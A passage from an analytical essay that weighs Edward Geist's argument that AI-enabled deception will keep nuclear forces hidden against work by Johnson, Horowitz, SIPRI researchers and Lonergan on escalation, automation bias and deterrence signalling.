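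AI target recognition has also failed in a way that should worry an attacker. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles viewed from nearly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate. Reports of the test date from 2021, so the 25% figure is not a measure of current systems. Overconfidence in unfamiliar conditions is a more lasting problem. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, writes that the Pentagon still lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be.

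Such software has been militarily useful in recent wars despite its errors. Automatic target recognition and rapid data processing let Israel carry out "orders of magnitude" more strikes in Gaza and Lebanon than it otherwise could have, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). But the number of strikes does not measure how many hit the right target. Israel could also keep looking and striking for months, while an attacker attempting a disarming strike gets one chance.

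Even after finding a launcher, an attacker may fail to destroy it. A long-range ballistic missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, the launcher can move in that time, and American nuclear missiles cannot receive a new target in flight. The attacker could instead bombard everywhere the launcher might have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or drive off them. At 36 warheads per launcher, attacking 100 launchers would take 3,600 warheads, more than twice the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each.

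Submarines are safer still. Fetter and Sankaran calculate what it would take to find them with quantum sensors. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of Russia. If a reliable quantum sensor could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, an attacker would need 10,000 drones constantly in the air to scan that area once a day. That is about as many aircraft as the world's airlines have in flight at any moment. Such sensors would be more useful in narrow straits, or for following a submarine that had already been found.

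### What faster AI changes

NP-hardness applies to every algorithm, including any that an AI invents or a neural network learns. No AI advance since 2023 changes the worst-case limits. Only a proof that P = NP would, and even then the resulting algorithms might be too slow to use. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that language models also have no performance guarantees when they reason about uncertain problems.

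Practical methods have more room to improve. A program can learn from experience which matches are worth checking, and AI can now do much of the writing and testing of tracking software. Both of Lin's qualifications depend on how well practical methods do in ordinary cases, so this progress makes the argument about computing time less reassuring than when the book came out.

The false-data argument has held up better, partly because AI also improves the fakes. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to produce decoy radio transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and think a defender could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. Researchers have also found that an image altered to fool one neural network often fools others, so a defender could develop disguises on its own software without seeing the attacker's. The attacker can train its software to resist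 known tricks, but researchers in a 2020 study defeated all 13 defences they tested.

Geist has since returned to the question with colleagues at RAND (Heitzenrater, Frelinger et al. 2026). They treat hiding versus finding as one of four basic military competitions that AI could alter, and they call their assessment preliminary.

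## How the book compares with other work on AI and nuclear stability

Geist starts by asking whether an attacker could find hidden weapons. Most other writers on AI and nuclear war worry at least as much that governments will blunder into using their weapons. They contradict Geist on a few points, but more often they describe dangers that would remain even if every launcher stayed hidden.

### Inadvertent escalation

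James Johnson, who lectures in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, published *AI and the Bomb* about six months before Geist's book came out, also from Oxford University Press. Johnson gives priority to *inadvertent escalation*, a slide into nuclear use that neither side intended. Arms Control Today's review, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), describes his opening scenario, a "flash war" between China and the United States in June 2025 that lasts less than two hours and kills millions of people. Afterwards, nobody on either side can explain what happened.

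Johnson takes the concept from the political scientist Barry Posen and adds the speed of modern software. Strategists often picture a crisis as a ladder, with each rung more dangerous than the last. Johnson thinks AI adds new rungs and shortcuts between them, so a government may misjudge which rung its opponent is on. Faster systems also leave less time to notice the mistake and back down. These risks can arise even when a human formally makes the decision to launch, because software that filters intelligence or ranks options already shapes that decision.

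Johnson also describes an "AI-security dilemma". In the ordinary security dilemma, one state arms to defend itself, its neighbours feel threatened, and they arm too. Johnson expects AI to make this worse because breakthroughs may come so fast that states fear being second. Commercial products such as communication satellites also have military uses, so a rival may mistake a peaceful project for a threat. The firms that build them respond to markets more than to governments. Geist's fog-of-war machines would probably worsen the same dilemma, since decoys and faked signals that protect a deterrent could also conceal preparations for an attack.

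Johnson argues by applying Cold War concepts to new technology and imagining how events might unfold. He uses "AI" as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyber operations, satellite navigation and 3D printing. This lets him cover many more routes to war than Geist does, but his scenarios show only that those routes are conceivable. Geist gives a more definite reason to expect one plan, the disarming strike, to fail.

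Geist and Johnson disagree most directly about mobile weapons. In his review of Geist, Lin names Johnson among the analysts who think AI will make these weapons easier to hunt, quoting a 2021 essay in which Johnson expects the hunt to become "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before". Geist could accept much of that and still hold that an attacker will miss enough launchers to suffer retaliation. Even if he is right, Johnson's flash war could still happen, because it doesn't depend on a successful hunt. A government could misread a fast-moving crisis, and fakes meant for its targeting software would add to the misleading evidence.

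Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* was received even more warmly than Geist's book. Arms Control Today's reviewer called it "the most important book about preventing nuclear war" of recent years and did not criticize it. About a year later, the same magazine published Lin's praise of Geist. The two books disagree about hunting mobile weapons, so the magazine's praise for both cannot show which is right. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan (2025) also reviewed Johnson's book for a journal of the American Political Science Association, so it has received attention from political scientists that Geist's seems to lack.

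Johnson offers more of the practical advice that Karadeniz found lacking in Geist's book. He suggests a ban on AI enhancements to nuclear forces as a possible first step, and wants AI companies to join governments in talks about reducing risk. *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, an account of a seminar at the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds proposals for better authentication codes for launch orders and stronger safeguards against cyberattack.

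### Catalytic war

Johnson also revives the Cold War idea of *catalytic war*, in which a third party tricks or provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. He thinks AI could enable states without nuclear weapons, and even non-state groups, to cause such a war. In the NTI seminar he imagined such a group spreading conspiracy theories, or damaging command systems, early-warning satellites and radars.

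Geist expects AI to favour deception, but he told Simon in the interview KBIA carries that faking an attack remained "pretty difficult" because of how governments confirm one. These views are consistent because a state hiding its launchers controls them and only has to leave the enemy unsure, whereas an outsider faking an attack has to make a government certain of one specific falsehood within minutes, without any missiles to show it.

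The United States looks for confirmation of a missile attack from both infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars, which track the missiles in flight. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider had a 1 in 100 chance of fooling each system. If the two chances were independent, the outsider would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling both.

That protection shrinks if all the data pass through one computer that an intruder can reach. In November 1979, a training tape in an American warning computer caused a false alarm that included the sensor readings of a realistic attack. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real.

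Johnson's milder examples are harder to dismiss. An outsider who disabled a warning satellite during a crisis would not need to fake a missile attack, and the state that lost the satellite might well blame its rival. Geist was answering a question about a faked attack, and he limited his answer to "the time being". He and Johnson could therefore both be right, since faking an attack could remain very difficult even as provocations become easier.

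### How far people trust the machine

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, focuses more on what people believe AI can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) describes three stages of trust in a new technology. At first people trust it too much, which leads to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence or judgment. After some disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves. With enough experience, their trust comes to match what the technology can do.

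Horowitz draws on experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick to illustrate automation bias. In the experiments, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. As an example of too little trust, Horowitz cites leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles although faster-firing ones were already mature.

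Horowitz considers the stage of excessive trust the most dangerous, partly because a military might overrate its AI surveillance and take chances in a crisis. This is a serious problem for anyone who finds Geist reassuring, because hidden launchers deter only an attacker that knows it cannot find them. A program as overconfident as the one the Air Force tested could lead a commander who trusted it to launch a disarming strike that would fail and still start a nuclear war. A fog-of-war machine could make this more likely if it fooled the enemy's software without lowering the software's confidence.

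Horowitz's other main claim is that states sure of their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. Automated warning systems and uncrewed nuclear weapons offer speed and endurance but are somewhat less reliable, and a state that expects to survive an attack needs the speed less. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. If he is right, Geist's optimism gains some support, because states confident that their weapons were well hidden would feel less pressure to automate.

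Russia doesn't fit this claim well. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz's explanation is that Russia feels weak in conventional forces and so relies more heavily on nuclear ones. That is plausible, but it means a state's behaviour depends on more than its second-strike capability, and there are only nine nuclear powers to test the idea on. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect stability.

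Like Geist, Horowitz doubts that AI will make a disarming strike practical, but for engineering reasons. An attacker would have to track every mobile launcher across a large country at once, send the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Small underwater drones have little room for batteries and sensors, and communicating through water is difficult, so a drone that found a submarine would struggle to follow it and report its position. Even monitoring the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI. Horowitz makes an exception for an attack out of the blue, when the defender would not be trying to hide.

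He also concedes that the danger will grow if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume. To show how much experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average respondent expected AI to carry out mathematical research in about 45 years. AI systems were doing so by 2026. Counting on slow progress in software would therefore be unwise, although better software does not by itself increase an underwater drone's battery capacity.

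### Large and small arsenals

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had studied the subject for several years before Geist's book appeared. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) drew on regional workshops with AI experts, scholars and arms-control practitioners. In its press release *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, SIPRI put two dangers first: competition in military AI, and states adopting AI in nuclear forces before it was ready.

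Vladislav Chernavskikh's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (SIPRI, 2024) takes up the second danger in discussing the obstacles to using AI in nuclear forces. One obstacle is that an enemy can cause mistakes in reconnaissance by corrupting the data a system learns from or manipulating its inputs in use. This is close to Geist's fog-of-war machine, but Chernavskikh treats it as a hazard for the state that adopts AI, while Geist sees an opportunity for the state that hides. Chernavskikh also reports that defences against such manipulation often make a system worse at detecting new threats, which might benefit a hider who kept inventing new disguises.

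In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025), Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examine AI outside the nuclear forces. They are most concerned about software that advises commanders and about growing autonomy in conventional weapons that could strike nuclear forces. Much military equipment supports both conventional and nuclear forces. If an AI-assisted cyberattack disabled a satellite that served both, the victim might respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar.

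Chernavskikh and Palayer qualify Geist's conclusion about whether arsenals would survive more than Johnson does. Citing the political scientist Charles Glaser, they expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, but think that smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. Similarly, in the invented arsenals, an attacker was unlikely to catch every launcher in a force of 20, but far less likely to do so in a force of 100. A general claim that AI favours the hider could therefore hold for Russia but offer Pakistan little reassurance. SIPRI has kept the question open, with a separate section on second-strike credibility in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

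### Deception and the signals that deterrence needs

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that a race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could make a disarming strike possible. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power deters its rivals from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Lonergan presents Geist as a more cautious writer who thinks AI may thicken the fog of war and so allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

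If false data can mislead even a superintelligent AI, as Geist and Blumenthal argued, a state that built one still could not be sure of disarming its enemy. That would weaken one reason for rivals to sabotage its project, though they might have many other reasons to fear it. Deception would also make the malfunction proposal harder to carry out, because a state has to know where a rival's project is and how far it has got. Lonergan already doubts that governments could define reliable signs that a rival was nearing the crucial point, and a rival skilled at deception could hide or fake those signs.

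Lonergan's remark about opacity suggests a more serious objection to Geist's optimism, although it is not directed at him. Lonergan calls opacity, which is closely related to deception, "a fundamental confounder of deterrence", because it obscures what an adversary can do and intends to do. Following Schelling, Lonergan explains that a deterrent threat must be clear and believable, and that the adversary must also trust that it will be spared if it complies. A state that floods its rival's sensors with fakes may protect its weapons but lose the ability to communicate either the threat or the assurance.

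Suppose a state sends its mobile missiles out of their bases as a warning. In this invented example, the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the missiles have left before it checks its sensors. The sensors report a departure 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't, so a report raises the rival's estimate to 67%. If decoys and faked radio traffic push the rate of false reports up to 60%, the same report raises the estimate only to 14%, and the rival will probably ignore a real warning. The rival would also find it harder to believe an honest attempt to calm the crisis by bringing the missiles home.

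The deceiver also has to decide how much to reveal. If the rival doesn't know its sensors are being fooled, it may trust its target list and attack. If the deceiver demonstrates its methods, the rival can learn to defeat them. To deter an attack, the deceiver has to convince the rival that the target list is wrong without revealing those methods. Lonergan makes a similar point about AI weapons in general, whose owners have strong reasons to hide the abilities they would need to display.

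The objection has limits, because a state can hide where its weapons are without hiding that it has them or would use them. Britain keeps the position of its missile submarine secret but says openly that one is always on patrol. In Russian doctrine, as *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025) describes it, leaving an adversary unsure about the scale, time and place of retaliation is even an advantage. States can also send messages through hotlines and public statements, but these work best when the sender has a reputation for honesty, which a state may damage by investing heavily in deceiving its rivals.

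Geist and Blumenthal conceded part of the problem in 2019, when they predicted a more jittery world in which even honest openness would be less convincing. Reconstructivism, which Karadeniz describes as aiming to change the assumptions an adversary uses to interpret events, doesn't avoid this problem, because a state still has to send its rival a believable message despite the confusion it has created. The objection therefore leaves intact Geist's argument that hidden weapons will survive, but it weakens the further inference that their survival will keep a crisis calm.

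### Who engages with Geist

Few of these writers test Geist's argument, and some had no chance to, because they published first.

| Work | Danger it puts first | Treatment of Geist's book |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson, *AI and the Bomb* | Inadvertent escalation | Published earlier |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Arms competition and premature adoption | Published earlier |
| Chernavskikh | Unreliable AI in nuclear forces | Lists a 2018 paper by Geist among earlier research, but not the book |
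| Chernavskikh and Palayer | Advice software and conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Does not cite it |
| Horowitz | Excessive trust in AI | Cites it in the opening footnote |
| Lonergan | No single danger | Summarizes it in two sentences |

Geist wrote the 2018 paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, at RAND with Andrew Lohn. SIPRI's March 2025 paper on governance also cites it. These citations show that SIPRI's researchers knew Geist's earlier work, but not what they thought of his later argument about deception.

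Horowitz's footnote lists twelve works to show that interest in the subject is growing, and the article never discusses Geist's argument. Horowitz and Geist both doubt that a disarming strike would work, but this is not evidence that one influenced the other. Horowitz had been writing about AI and nuclear stability since at least 2019, and his arguments about moving launchers and weak batteries do not draw on theoretical computer science.

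Lonergan comes closest to engaging with the book, stating Geist's main claim accurately and setting it against a rival view, but then turns to defining terms without assessing whether the claim is true. Even Lin, who told every strategic analyst to read Geist, did not mention the book in the 2025 article and warned there that AI with advanced sensors might make submarines much less survivable.
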